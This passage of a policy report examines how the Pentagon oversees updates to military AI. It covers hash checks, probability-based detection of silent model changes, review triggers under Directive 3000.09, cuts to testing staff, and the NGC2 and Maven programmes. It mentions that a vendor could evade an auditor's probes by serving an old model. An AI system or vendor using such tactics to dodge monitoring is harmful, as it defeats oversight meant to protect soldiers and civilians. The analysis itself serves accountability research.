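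An older comparison of GPT-4 versions is evidence of how much behaviour can change between versions, but not of a hidden update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, "without any version change". Chauvin and colleagues point out that the researchers had compared two openly different versions.

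Public documents rarely show whether the model in use is the version that was tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine AI companies, including the four that signed Pentagon agreements in July 2025. Seven published numerical safety results, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the safety report. Only Anthropic named a fixed version that it had evaluated, and some of its results still came from other internal versions. The Chinese company DeepSeek used one name for ten successive releases over 19 months. The study looked only at public information, so the Pentagon may be able to see more.

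The check is easiest when the government holds a fixed copy. An auditor can use a hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. The procedure would have three steps:

1. During the tests, the testers calculate hashes for the model, instructions, filters and settings, and store them with the results where neither the vendor nor the programme office can edit them.
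2. Later, without warning, the auditor calculates the hashes again from the files on the machines that soldiers use.
3. If any hash differs, the auditor asks for the record of the change and for tests of the new version.

Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, already identifies each model it serves by a hash, so the method is practical. But a hash cannot cover everything in a version, because a live data feed changes constantly and a connected tool may run on another organisation's server. The auditor would need to keep a dated list of these connections and check the tools separately.

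Integrators and hosting companies can also make changes. Abraham and Bucknall found that Microsoft's Azure service applied a content filter by default, while OpenAI's own service for the same model did not. Hosts may also store a model's weights less precisely to save computing power, and only one of the seven hosts in the study disclosed the precision it used. An auditor should therefore check the system that soldiers use, because the vendor's original may behave differently.

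When a model runs in a vendor's cloud, an auditor without access to its files has to infer changes from its answers. The auditor can repeat old test questions, but an unchanged model does not always give the same answers. In the 2023 comparison, the same version gave different answers to the same question in up to 7% of cases, so a small difference between two sets of answers may not mean the model has changed.

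Chauvin and colleagues developed a more sensitive check. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text before producing one. The researchers repeatedly sent the letter "x", averaged the probabilities for the first piece of the reply, and compared the averages over time. Their method could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking one service every hour would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method that asks 100 mathematics questions.

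They then monitored 189 commercial services for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected models whose weights are public, and none affected the 19 OpenAI services they followed. The researchers could not confirm the changes independently. Two hosting companies replied to their questions but declined to give details, although one said it makes changes regularly.

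An auditor can use this check to detect that something has changed, but not to find out what changed or whether it matters. New server hardware can trigger it, just as a new model can. The check also works only if the service reveals its probabilities, and 23% of the services available through one large gateway did. A vendor that wanted to hide a change could recognise the auditor's question and answer it with the old model. Varying the questions and sending them through ordinary users' accounts would make this harder.

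Cryptography could in principle provide firmer evidence by proving that a particular model produced a particular answer. Chauvin and colleagues describe one method that takes several minutes to create a proof for a medium-sized model, which is too slow for most military work. A faster method requires the vendor's cooperation, which the Pentagon could write into the contract, along with access to the probabilities and permission for independent testers to use the service. That permission matters because six of the nine companies that Abraham and Bucknall examined have public terms that restrict such testing or could be read that way.

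## The Pentagon's own reviews: what triggers them and who carries them out

Testers will compare two versions of a military AI system only if someone is required to run the comparison or chooses to. The Pentagon's rules require approval by senior officials, repeat testing and legal review for weapons. But each requirement has its own trigger, and an update to a tool that suggests targets at a headquarters might not trigger any of them. Even when a rule applies, the offices that carry it out are short of staff.

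### Senior review of autonomous weapons

The main policy is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires three officials to approve any weapon that chooses and attacks its own targets, first before formal development and again before fielding. The first approval comes from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second most senior military officer. For the second, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the one for research and engineering. Two of the three officials are civilians each time, and any of the three can stop the weapon.

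Before the military fields a weapon, the officials verify that operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", that realistic tests have measured the weapon's reliability, and that lawyers have reviewed it. They also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use, and that developers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Under the directive, quick updates are therefore a safeguard, although each one may make the weapon less like the version the officials approved.

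The Congressional Research Service (2026) reads the directive's requirement for "human judgment" to mean that a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate on its own. This reading fits the text much better than a defence official's claim, quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". The directive sets out how officials can approve weapons that attack without further human action. The Congressional Research Service also points out that US policy does not prohibit such weapons.

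Four groups of weapons need no senior review:

- Semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.
- Weapons that defend bases or crewed ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people.
- Weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, under the same two conditions.
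- Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against objects.

The defensive exemptions exist because a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond to a salvo of missiles. The directive also leaves out cyber tools, mines and unarmed vehicles altogether. Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that it does not bind the CIA, which has played an active part in the use of armed drones.

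Any official involved in the reviews can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them for "urgent military need". The directive does not define urgency or limit how long a waiver lasts, though the department must report waivers to Congress. Human Rights Watch called for limited use of waivers and for transparent reviews. Limiting waivers is harder under the January strategy's wartime approach to risk, because an official who takes that approach literally could find almost any need urgent.

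Transparency has improved little. The Pentagon has been "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive to particular weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* found neither reports that the United States has deployed a fully autonomous offensive weapon nor a direct denial from the department. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether senior review has stopped weapons, changed them or rarely taken place.

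### When a modified weapon needs a new approval

A modified version of a weapon that has passed senior review must go through that review again if it meets two conditions. Its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures must "substantially differ" from those of the approved version, and the difference must take the weapon outside the scope of the earlier approval. The table applies this test and the exemptions to hypothetical updates.

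| Update | New senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Security patch for an approved autonomous drone | Almost certainly not | The drone's algorithms and use stay substantially the same |
| Retraining the drone to recognise tanks under new camouflage | Depends on the earlier approval | The algorithm and the expected countermeasures have changed, but perhaps within the approved scope |
| Adding radar trucks to the targets of a drone approved only for tanks | Probably | The set of targets has changed |
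| Letting a semi-autonomous drone attack targets that no operator has selected | Yes, unless another exemption applies | The drone has become an autonomous weapon |
| Retraining an aid that suggests targets to a gunner | No | The gunner still selects each target |

As the camouflage example shows, the wording of the original approval largely determines how often officials review a weapon again. Developers could retrain a drone approved for "armoured vehicles in open country" for years without another review, but almost every retraining would need the officials' signatures if they had approved one recognition model for two types of tank. The department does not publish these approvals.

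The armed service that owns the weapon also has to recognise that an update meets the test and submit the weapon for review. If unsure, it can consult a working group with members from the policy, legal, testing and AI offices, but the directive doesn't require it to. A programme office that honestly considers an update minor may never consult anyone outside its service.

Software makes it especially easy to turn a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, although in practice an operator makes the final decision to attack. That limit comes from how the drone's designers and users have chosen to run it, not from the hardware. A programmer might need only an afternoon to remove a confirmation step, and the change would turn an exempt weapon into one that needs three senior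 approvals. The directive forbids commanders to modify a weapon beyond its exemption without approval, but an overseer who looks only at the drone's name and airframe would see no difference.

An update can also expand what a weapon does under an exemption without clearly violating the exemption's terms. Just Security describes a swarm of drones sent to attack a formation of tanks that scatters before they arrive. The directive allows an operator to select a "specific target group" and lists a formation of tanks as an example, but it does not settle whether the drones may then search the area for each tank that supposedly belonged to the group. New software that made the drones better at this search would widen the effect of the operator's one decision, yet the weapon could still be classed as semi-autonomous.

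### Tests after a change

The directive's testing rules cover far more weapons than senior review does. They also apply to semi-autonomous weapons, whichever acquisition process a programme uses and whether or not the operational test office, DOT&E, oversees it. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational tests, "any further changes" must undergo appropriate testing to ensure that "critical safety features have not been degraded". In effect, every software update needs at least a regression test. Testers should use automated tools whenever feasible.

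Some changes need extra testing, and the directive describes them using two terms from conventional software engineering. An operating state is what a system is doing. An armed drone, for example, might be travelling, searching, tracking, waiting for confirmation or attacking. A state transition matrix records which states can follow which. If an update adds a state, such as sharing targets with other drones, testers must examine how the drone behaves in it. If an update lets the drone go straight from tracking to attacking, the whole system may need a new operational test. DOT&E directs both kinds of testing.

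These triggers work well for software whose behaviour programmers write out as rules, but less well for a learned model, because retraining can change which vehicles the drone tracks without changing any of its states or transitions. If the new model mistakes a lorry for a tank, the driver is in danger even though the drone has moved through the same approved sequence of states.

A conscientious tester has grounds to go further. The directive also instructs testers to look for "other relevant changes", and requires the weapon's owner to monitor for changes that call for more testing to prevent unintended attacks. But it does not define "critical safety feature". A programme office that takes the term to mean the abort command and the geographic limits could pass a retrained model that had become worse at recognising targets, while an office that includes the rate of mistaken targets would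 have to measure that rate again for each update. This choice probably affects more updates than senior review does, and the directive leaves much of it to DOT&E.

### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on 5 June 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the secretary of defense 90 days to issue it and required a review of the text every year. Previously, the department had to reissue, update or cancel its directives only every ten years, a Pentagon official told Breaking Defense. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle tied to the progress of AI. Yearly revision could help the rules catch up with the technology, but it would not trigger a review of any particular weapon.

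The deadline was 3 September. The revision was still pending in late July, when Just Security published its analysis, and the Pentagon does not appear to have released it by early December. The Pentagon may be late, or it may have finished the revision without publishing it. The 2023 text is therefore the latest public version, and nobody outside the government can say whether a new one would require more or less testing after a system update.

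The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can "materially modify" an AI system that people depend on for their missions without the government's knowledge and approval. On its face, this would bar a vendor from silently changing a system in its own cloud. It also seems to conflict with OpenAI's "full discretion" over the filters around its models, at least if a change of filter counts as material. The memorandum does not define "materially", and the approval can come from any part of the federal government, including the programme office that wants the update. The requirement does not cover changes that the armed forces make themselves.

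Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed of the rewrite. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026) warned the secretary in a letter that weakening the directive's safeguards risked friendly fire and harm to civilians. He asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire caused by autonomous weapons, semi-autonomous weapons or "targeting recommendations" from AI, and whether the group that develops autonomous weapons had staff dedicated to preventing civilian harm.

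Even a fast rewrite could strengthen the current text by closing its gaps, and Just Security recommends tightening its definitions without replacing them. Gallego's concern is still reasonable, because the memorandum directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and, as DefenseScoop reports, reverses several Biden administration oversight requirements. Officials following those instructions may find it easier to remove tests than to add them.

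The memorandum also ordered the development, by 3 October, of standard methods for testing AI in national security work. It gave the task to the director of national intelligence and to the secretary of defense, acting through the head of the National Security Agency, which specialises in intercepting communications and protecting government networks. White House officials were to review the methods before any publication. The memorandum does not mention DOT&E, although Directive 3000.09 puts that office in charge of standards for realistic operational tests. The new methods may therefore be better at testing a model's vulnerability to attack than at finding the mistakes it makes in the field.

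Some senators want to put the review process into statute, which would prevent a secretary from removing it by rewriting a directive. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included this in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence policy act, finished on 10 June. The draft urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons, but would require human supervision, a means of stopping an attack, and records of how each weapon selected its targets. It also relies on DOT&E to ensure that the weapons work as expected, in a year when the Pentagon asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

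### Whether new software makes a new weapon

Lawyers conduct a narrower review than senior officials do, checking whether soldiers can use a weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to check this when they develop or acquire "a new weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers consider whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether soldiers can direct it at a specific military target. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it, and reviews weapons under its own policy instead. Directive 3000.09 requires a legal review of the "acquisition, procurement, or modification" of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons.

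Article 36 does not specify when changed software makes a weapon new. In its 2006 guide to these reviews, the International Committee of the Red Cross advised states to review a weapon again if they modify it after it has passed. The American directive also covers modifications, but it does not specify how large a modification must be to require a review. Read literally, the word could cover every security patch, and reviewing them all would overwhelm the lawyers and teach them very little.

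A more useful criterion is whether the update could change the legal conclusion. If lawyers approved a drone because trials showed that it could tell tanks from lorries, retraining its recognition model could change their conclusion, but a clearer map display would not. Neither lawyers nor engineers can judge the retrained model by reading it. The lawyers need test results from the new version, because a review based on older tests covers only the older version.

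Software that suggests targets may not count as a weapon under the American directive, depending partly on where it runs. The directive classes a weapon that identifies possible targets and points them out to its operator as a semi-autonomous weapon system, so a targeting aid built into an armed vehicle needs testing and legal review. But the directive does not apply to systems that are "not weapon systems". A headquarters program that sends a list of targets to many units can plausibly fall outside it, even if the program uses the same model as the vehicle's aid and influences many more attacks.

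Article 36 covers a "means or method of warfare", which is wider than a weapon and could include software that proposes or ranks targets, because such software can determine how an army chooses whom to attack. States have not agreed on this reading. One argument for leaving the software out is that it harms nobody until a person acts on it. Maps and radios also help soldiers find targets, and lawyers do not review them as weapons, but a map does not propose or rank targets as this software does.

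The line between weapons and headquarters software was easier to defend when the software that chose a target usually sat inside the missile. CSIS, a Washington think tank, argues that the chain of software behind an attack should itself count as a weapon system. That would bring headquarters tools under the testing and legal rules for weapons. But while a person still selected each target, it would trigger senior review only if the Pentagon also changed its definition of an autonomous weapon, as CSIS recommends. Just Security notes that AI agents that plan and carry out operations in several steps also have no clear place in the current categories.

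Britain and Australia have ratified the protocol, so they have a treaty obligation to review new weapons. Their published rules on AI also differ from America's in ways that matter for updates. Britain's defence ministry has a general rulebook on AI, JSP 936, which requires "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional discussion. The rulebook covers AI across the ministry, including planning tools that are not weapons. However, the phrase is about as open to interpretation as America's "appropriate levels of human judgment", and wider coverage does not guarantee a stricter review.

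In a 2019 paper for a United Nations group of experts, Australia presented control over autonomous weapons as a series of checks, including legal review, that runs from design and testing to evaluation after use. This suits changing software better than a single examination before purchase, because later checks can catch problems that could not have been known earlier. Its value still depends on whether the people responsible for the later checks learn that the software has changed. Like most states, Britain and Australia keep the results of individual reviews confidential, so outsiders cannot compare how they handle an actual update.

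### The testers who remain

DoDM 5000.101, the Pentagon's manual on operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires the government's test data to be independent of the contractor's training data. Without this rule, a model might do well because it had been trained on the test data, or because the vendor's test images had the same gaps as its training images.

Independent test data takes a lot of work to create and maintain. For a targeting aid, someone has to photograph the right vehicles in the right terrain and weather, label the images correctly and keep them from the vendor. A new type of target or a new region requires more images. If the vendor learns what is in the test set, the government has to replace part of it. Automated tests then make each later version easy to examine, but only while people keep the data current and can interpret surprising results.

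DOT&E now has fewer people for such work. On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to eliminate functions that were redundant or not required by law. The order cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and ended contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The number had recovered to 45 by September 2025.

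The office also oversees fewer programmes. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) counted 173 on the office's oversight list in 2025, down from the 265 that Defense News reports for the year before. Some of the 92 programmes that left the list had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and DOT&E decided that others no longer needed oversight. But the list had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous four years. There were about 2.1 programmes for each civilian post before the order and 3.8 after the partial recovery. These ratios are rough, since the posts include administrative staff and leave out military personnel.

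The staffing numbers probably understate the loss, because expertise matters too. The officers who assess individual programmes told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. Defense News mentions gaps in electronic warfare, which includes jamming and deception, two of the tactics an enemy is most likely to use against an autonomous weapon. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, though new units for cyber and space grew faster than most of the office. When work stopped on a support contract, staff had trouble accessing test data for about two months. A vendor could release a new version in that time, while testers would have struggled to look up the results for the old one.

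DOT&E's coverage is thinnest among the Pentagon's fastest-moving programmes. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the "middle tier" of acquisition, a shortened process for prototypes and rapid fielding. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its work on these programmes. Some DOT&E officers worried that the armed services could use the process to avoid operational tests otherwise required by law. These figures do not separate AI programmes from others, and DOT&E oversight of a programme does not mean that testers examine each update.

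GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of weapons with undocumented faults reaching soldiers, but it did not identify a case where this had happened. A known failure would be stronger evidence, though a shortage of testers might also leave such a failure undiscovered. GAO made no formal recommendations. In June 2026, DOT&E was analysing its own workload after questions from Congress.

In his memorandum, Hegseth projected savings of $300 million a year and argued that the changes would improve the "lethality, readiness, and efficiency" of the armed forces. In a speech that November he gave a broader reason: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." On this view, a programme that moves fast may waste money on something that fails, but soldiers are safer because they get better equipment sooner. The trade makes sense when a failure shows up before the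 equipment reaches a unit, such as when a prototype drone crashes on a test range.

It makes less sense for AI that the armed forces update in the field. If a new model goes to users within 30 days, there may be no stage at which a failure costs only money. A targeting aid that has become less accurate puts soldiers and civilians at risk from the day of the update, and operational testers' job is to find this out first. The argument for removing duplicate work is sounder. Automated regression tests could do some of the work the office's staff used to do by hand, but someone independent still has to choose the tests and read the results.

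### An AI office responsible for speed and safety

The Chief Digital and AI Office could in principle fill part of the gap. Directive 3000.09 requires it to monitor and evaluate the AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, issue guidance on testing it, and help turn the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI into requirements that testers can check. The office also has a member in the working group that advises on senior reviews. But alongside these safety duties, it has the job of removing barriers to AI adoption, which a February 2022 memo had already assigned to it. The January 2026 strategy added the 30-day target and the monthly figures on speed.

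The office also lost some standing in August 2025, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg, to whom it had reported directly, had it report instead to the under secretary for research and engineering. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls this "an effective demotion". In his memo, Feinberg justified the move as a way to speed up delivery, link research and operations more closely, and simplify management and oversight while keeping the office's legal responsibilities intact.

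Most of the public argument about the move concerned speed. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led the AI office's predecessor, thought it would signal to the armed forces that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected it to create a "powerful innovation engine". Neither side paid much attention to how it affected the reviews. Emil Michael, the under secretary who now supervises the AI office, is also one of the three officials who must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins. He also oversees the standards for testing it during development. He therefore has to get AI into use quickly and also help decide whether some of it is ready to proceed.

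Combining these roles has practical advantages. The people who bring in a model have engineers, access to the vendor and the ability to fix faults. A separate reviewer without technical staff would have to rely on them anyway. But an AI office that delays a release to investigate a doubtful result makes its monthly figures worse. Congress avoided a similar conflict over operational tests by having DOT&E report to it directly. The AI office is well placed to produce evidence about a new version, but its approval of that version deserves less weight because it has a stake in the answer.

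Moving the AI office higher in the hierarchy would not remove the conflict. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress once ordered the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the armed forces, to report directly to the secretary. Officials had reportedly complained that reporting to the research under secretary "impeded its influence". Congress could do the same for the AI office, which would give its leaders more authority over the armed services, but they would still have to meet the 30-day target.

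The Pentagon also has few staff assigned to responsible AI. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, reported a GAO finding that the office chosen in 2022 to oversee the military's responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026. If each of the eight companies with agreements for classified networks released a new version every six weeks, they would release about 70 a year, or 23 for each of the three employees. Nobody expects the three to examine every release themselves, but they could hardly check how well others were doing it.

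Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence policy act requires another review team, drawn from across the Pentagon, to assess AI models. According to LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, the act's central requirements are a standard framework for assessing the models the department already uses and guidelines for buying future ones. A common framework would make it easier for the armed services to reuse one another's tests. There appears to be no public account of whether the team has begun work or who serves on it.

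Much will depend on whether the team counts a new version of a model the department already has as a new model. If it doesn't, one assessment could cover years of updates. If it does, the team would need a way to assess dozens of versions a year, and far more people than the responsible-AI office had in February.

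## What Congress, auditors and the public can see

Reviewers inside the Pentagon can ask a programme office which version of a system it is running. Members of Congress, auditors, journalists and citizens mostly depend on documents that officials must send them or that someone leaks. Those documents usually describe programmes, money and schedules, so they may not show that a targeting aid has received a new model.

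### What each channel would reveal

Suppose the new model makes the aid worse at recognising lorries, and the programme office has followed every rule. The table gives the likely result for each channel.

| Channel | What it normally reveals | Would it reveal this update? |
|---|---|---|
| Budget documents | Money requested for a programme or group of programmes | No, unless the update needed its own funding |
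| Annual report on prototype OTAs | Participants, payments, purpose and status of projects | Probably not |
| Waiver notices under Directive 3000.09 | Autonomous weapons that skipped senior review | No, because the aid needs no senior review |
| Hearings | Answers to members' questions | Only if a member knew to ask |
| GAO audits | Whatever the request or mandate covers | Possibly, a year or more later |
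| Inspector-general inquiries | Records connected with a suspected fault | Possibly, if someone complained |
| Freedom of Information Act requests | Unclassified records that the requester can describe | Unlikely |
| The press | Whatever a source is willing to disclose | Possibly, within weeks |

Budget figures are too broad to show a change of software. GAO's *Army Modernization* (2026) reports that the Army requested about $3.3 billion in fiscal 2026 for its new battlefield network, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). Of this, $1.7 billion was for radios, satellite links and other means of moving data, $1.2 billion was for computing infrastructure, and $355 million, or 11%, was for the applications that soldiers use and the shared data layer, which includes AI services. A new AI model could change what a commander sees on screen without changing any of these figures.

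The funding also lasts longer than each version of the software. The Army can generally spend procurement funds for three years and research funds for two. If a supplier delivers a version every six weeks, two years of research money could pay for about 17 versions, nearly all of them written after Congress voted.

The Army wants even broader budget categories. For fiscal 2026, Congress let it merge 13 budget lines for drones, defences against drones and electronic warfare, the trade site Executive Gov reported. Michael Obadal, the Army's under secretary, plans to do the same for NGC2. In Breaking Defense's *Army official to industry*, he described cutting budget lines by about 30% in one year and another 35% the next. If the second cut applies to the lines left by the first, fewer than half will remain.

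The Army has a sensible reason for merging budget lines. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, argued that a separate line for tactical radios creates a constituency that wants to keep buying the same radios. Merged lines let officials move money to something better. But the budget would no longer show committees when money moved from one product to another. Obadal promised to tell members about such moves in real time, so members would rely more on the Army keeping that promise.

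The Pentagon lacks a complete list of what the armed services are developing. The Washington Times (2026) reported a GAO finding that the department's research and engineering office knows about only 70% to 80% of the services' work in AI and several other fields. That office now supervises the Chief Digital and AI Office. Tracking a project often depends on "who you know". The Pentagon also keeps its inventories of AI projects secret, as Toh and Ayoub note, although its unclassified spending reportedly covered more than 800 projects by 2023.

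The annual report to Congress on prototype OTAs is more specific than the budget. The provision reproduced in the U.S. Code requires it to give each project's participants, payments, purpose and status, along with examples of successes and difficulties. The report must be unclassified but can have a classified annex. However, a software project could accurately be reported as "in development" through a dozen versions, and the provision does not require the report to list them.

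Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 defence policy act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists the required contents: the reason, a description of the weapon or technology, and how long the department expects the waiver to last. The notices go to the defence committees, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. A committee could learn from a notice that an autonomous weapon was about to enter service without the usual approval. But if a service wrongly decides that its retrained drone needs no new review, it will not ask for a waiver, and the committee will not receive a notice.

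Inspectors general can demand the records of a particular version and trace them to a contractor, but they need a reason to look, most likely a complaint from an operator. A citizen who files a Freedom of Information Act request has to describe the records, which is difficult for an update nobody has announced. The Pentagon can also withhold classified material and companies' confidential business information, and test results for a targeting aid may well be both. Members of Congress can avoid some of these obstacles in hearings by asking a general question, such as how many targeting tools changed models in the past year.

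### When GAO can inspect a company's records

GAO's auditors can ask for documents that nobody outside the programme office would otherwise see. Under a prototype OTA, their access to the company's own files comes from one subsection of the U.S. Code. It requires any agreement that provides for payments of more than $5 million in total to include a clause letting the Comptroller General, who heads GAO, examine the records of every party. The clause also covers "any entity that participates in the performance of the agreement", so GAO can examine the records of a company that supplies the model as well as those of the integrator that signed the agreement.

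The table shows how the exceptions work.

| Situation | What the law lets GAO examine in the company's files |
|---|---|
| The agreement pays $5 million or less | Nothing, because the law requires no access clause |
| It pays more, and in the previous year the company had a standard contract with an audit clause | The company's records, at GAO's discretion |
| It pays more, but the company's only government agreements in the previous year were OTAs or cooperative agreements with some audit access | Only the types of record that those agreements opened to the government |
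| It pays more, but the company had no agreement with government audit access in the previous year | Nothing, because the requirement does not apply |
| The head of the buying organisation waives the clause as contrary to the public interest | Nothing, but Congress and GAO must receive the reasons before the agreement begins |
| More than three years have passed since the final payment | Nothing, because the right has expired |

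These terms are current. The fiscal 2026 act changed only a spelling elsewhere in the section, as the updated U.S. Code records.

OTAs are partly meant to attract companies that have never dealt with government auditors, and the exceptions help them do so. Under the exceptions, an AI company could also receive $100 million through its first defence agreement without having to open its files to GAO. That agreement would stay exempt even if the company later signed a standard contract, because the exception depends on the year before the OTA. The company could supply years of updates under the exempt agreement. The subsection also refers to agreements that carry out prototype projects, which makes it less clear whether a production OTA needs the clause.

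GAO also has a general right to the Pentagon's own records. If an agency refuses access, the U.S. Code's *Availability of information and inspection of records* provision lets GAO sue 20 days after filing a formal report on the refusal. GAO can also subpoena private records that a law or an agreement entitles it to see. It can therefore read a test report that a company has already given to the Pentagon, even if the company is exempt from the OTA clause. But for an exempt company, GAO can see only what the programme office collected, which depends on what the negotiators asked for.

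### Next Generation Command and Control

NGC2 is meant to combine maps, messages, sensor data and planning tools for soldiers and commanders. In July 2025, the Army announced a prototype OTA with a team led by Anduril, a maker of drones and military software (U.S. Army's *Army announces Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) prototype award* (2025)). The agreement was worth $100 million and included Palantir and Microsoft as partners, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025). By August, the Army had signed another OTA, this one with Lockheed Martin, for a second version of the software.

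At that price, the Anduril agreement was far below the $500 million threshold at which the defence committees must receive advance notice. But Army officials told GAO that equipping a single division with the wider programme's whole network, including hardware, costs more than $1 billion.

Anduril boasted that it had a prototype working in a battlefield test eight weeks after the award. In an internal memo on 5 September, Gabriele Chiulli, the Army official responsible for the prototype's security authorisation, described it as "very high risk". Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, regardless of security clearance, and the system kept no log of what users did. It also ran third-party applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 vulnerabilities still to be assessed.

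Chiulli also criticised the Army for what seemed to be "a rush to get capabilities into the system without actual oversight", according to an extract in Pomerleau's *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*.

The public learned of the memo in early October, when Breaking Defense published its contents and Reuters followed. Anduril called it "an outdated snapshot", and Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, described the memo as part of a process for finding and reducing weaknesses. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reported the Army's account that it had worked with the developer to deal with the problems.

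If that account is right, many details of the criticism were out of date within four weeks. But closing particular gaps does not answer Chiulli's complaint that the Army was adding software faster than it could check it. Answering it would require evidence about how the Army approved the next few releases. Anduril and the Army could say that the current version was safe, but outsiders had no second assessment to compare with the first.

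Later reports suggest that the process improved. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (August 2026) described a platform with more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Joe Welch, who leads the Army's modernisation of command systems, said that every application now went through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. During a recent test, monitoring software had detected unusual behaviour in one application and isolated it automatically. All of this comes from Army officials and concerns security, so it does not establish whether the AI gives commanders accurate information.

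In the fiscal 2026 defence act, Congress lets the Army spend only half of its NGC2 money until the Army provides more information about procurement, testing, integration and fielding, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*. If the limit applied to the full $3.3 billion request, it would hold back about $1.65 billion.

The House text of this provision came from *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Garbarino, 2025), drafted on 27 August, nine days before Chiulli wrote the memo, so the memo cannot have inspired it. News of the memo may still have helped the provision survive.

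Garbarino's draft amendment called for funding plans, a comparison of costs and capabilities, testing plans, and an explanation of how new equipment would resist disruption and work with existing systems. In the draft, "high assurance" refers to a type of encryption certified by the National Security Agency, although The Washington Times described the condition as a demand to show "with 'high assurance' that the project was secure". The Army could have answered every item in the draft without disclosing that NGC2 had no record of its users' actions.

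Public accounts do not make clear whether the Army has delivered the report. Meanwhile, by late July 2026, Army leaders were calling the NGC2 programme "ready to scale" (U.S. Army's *Army leaders*), and the Army had requested $4 billion for it in fiscal 2027.

GAO published its own audit on 20 August 2026 after 19 months of work. It approved of how the Army gathered soldiers' opinions and adjusted its plans, but found that the Army could not tell whether it would meet its goal of equipping 11 divisions and four corps by the end of fiscal 2032. The Army had no schedule showing which units would get the network each year, and no estimate of the lifetime cost. The Pentagon accepted both of GAO's recommendations and said that the Army had since produced a schedule through 2032, according to Executive Gov.

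The auditors had access to material on particular stages of the software. The Army had planned monthly exercises from August 2025 to March 2026, and its test command wrote detailed evaluations after several NGC2 tests. One evaluation, of an exercise in January and February, reported progress in AI and noted that testers had not pushed the communications equipment to its limits. GAO could have used such reports to compare versions, but it was examining whether the Army could afford and deliver the network, so its audit contains no such comparison.

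### Maven

Maven began in 2017, long before NGC2, as a pilot project in which Google, Palantir and other companies developed software to pick out people and objects in drone and satellite images. Congress gained when the experiment became a permanent "programme of record", which has its own long-term funding in the defence budget. Military users have used Maven's tools to find targets in Iraq, Syria, Yemen and Ukraine.

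Spending is relatively easy to track. Palantir received a $480 million contract for Maven, and the Pentagon now plans to spend nearly $1.3 billion on the Maven Smart System through 2029, which Toh and Ayoub put at almost three times the amount originally budgeted in 2024. A member of Congress who saw these figures would know that commanders were relying on the system far more than planned, and could ask why.

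The figures would not show how the system had changed. Maven started by analysing images but now also uses mobile phone locations, social media, radar and infrared sensors. Each new source counts as an update here, and some raise privacy questions that image analysis did not. Adding Claude was another large change. A contract for software licences can cover the product before and after all these updates at the same price.

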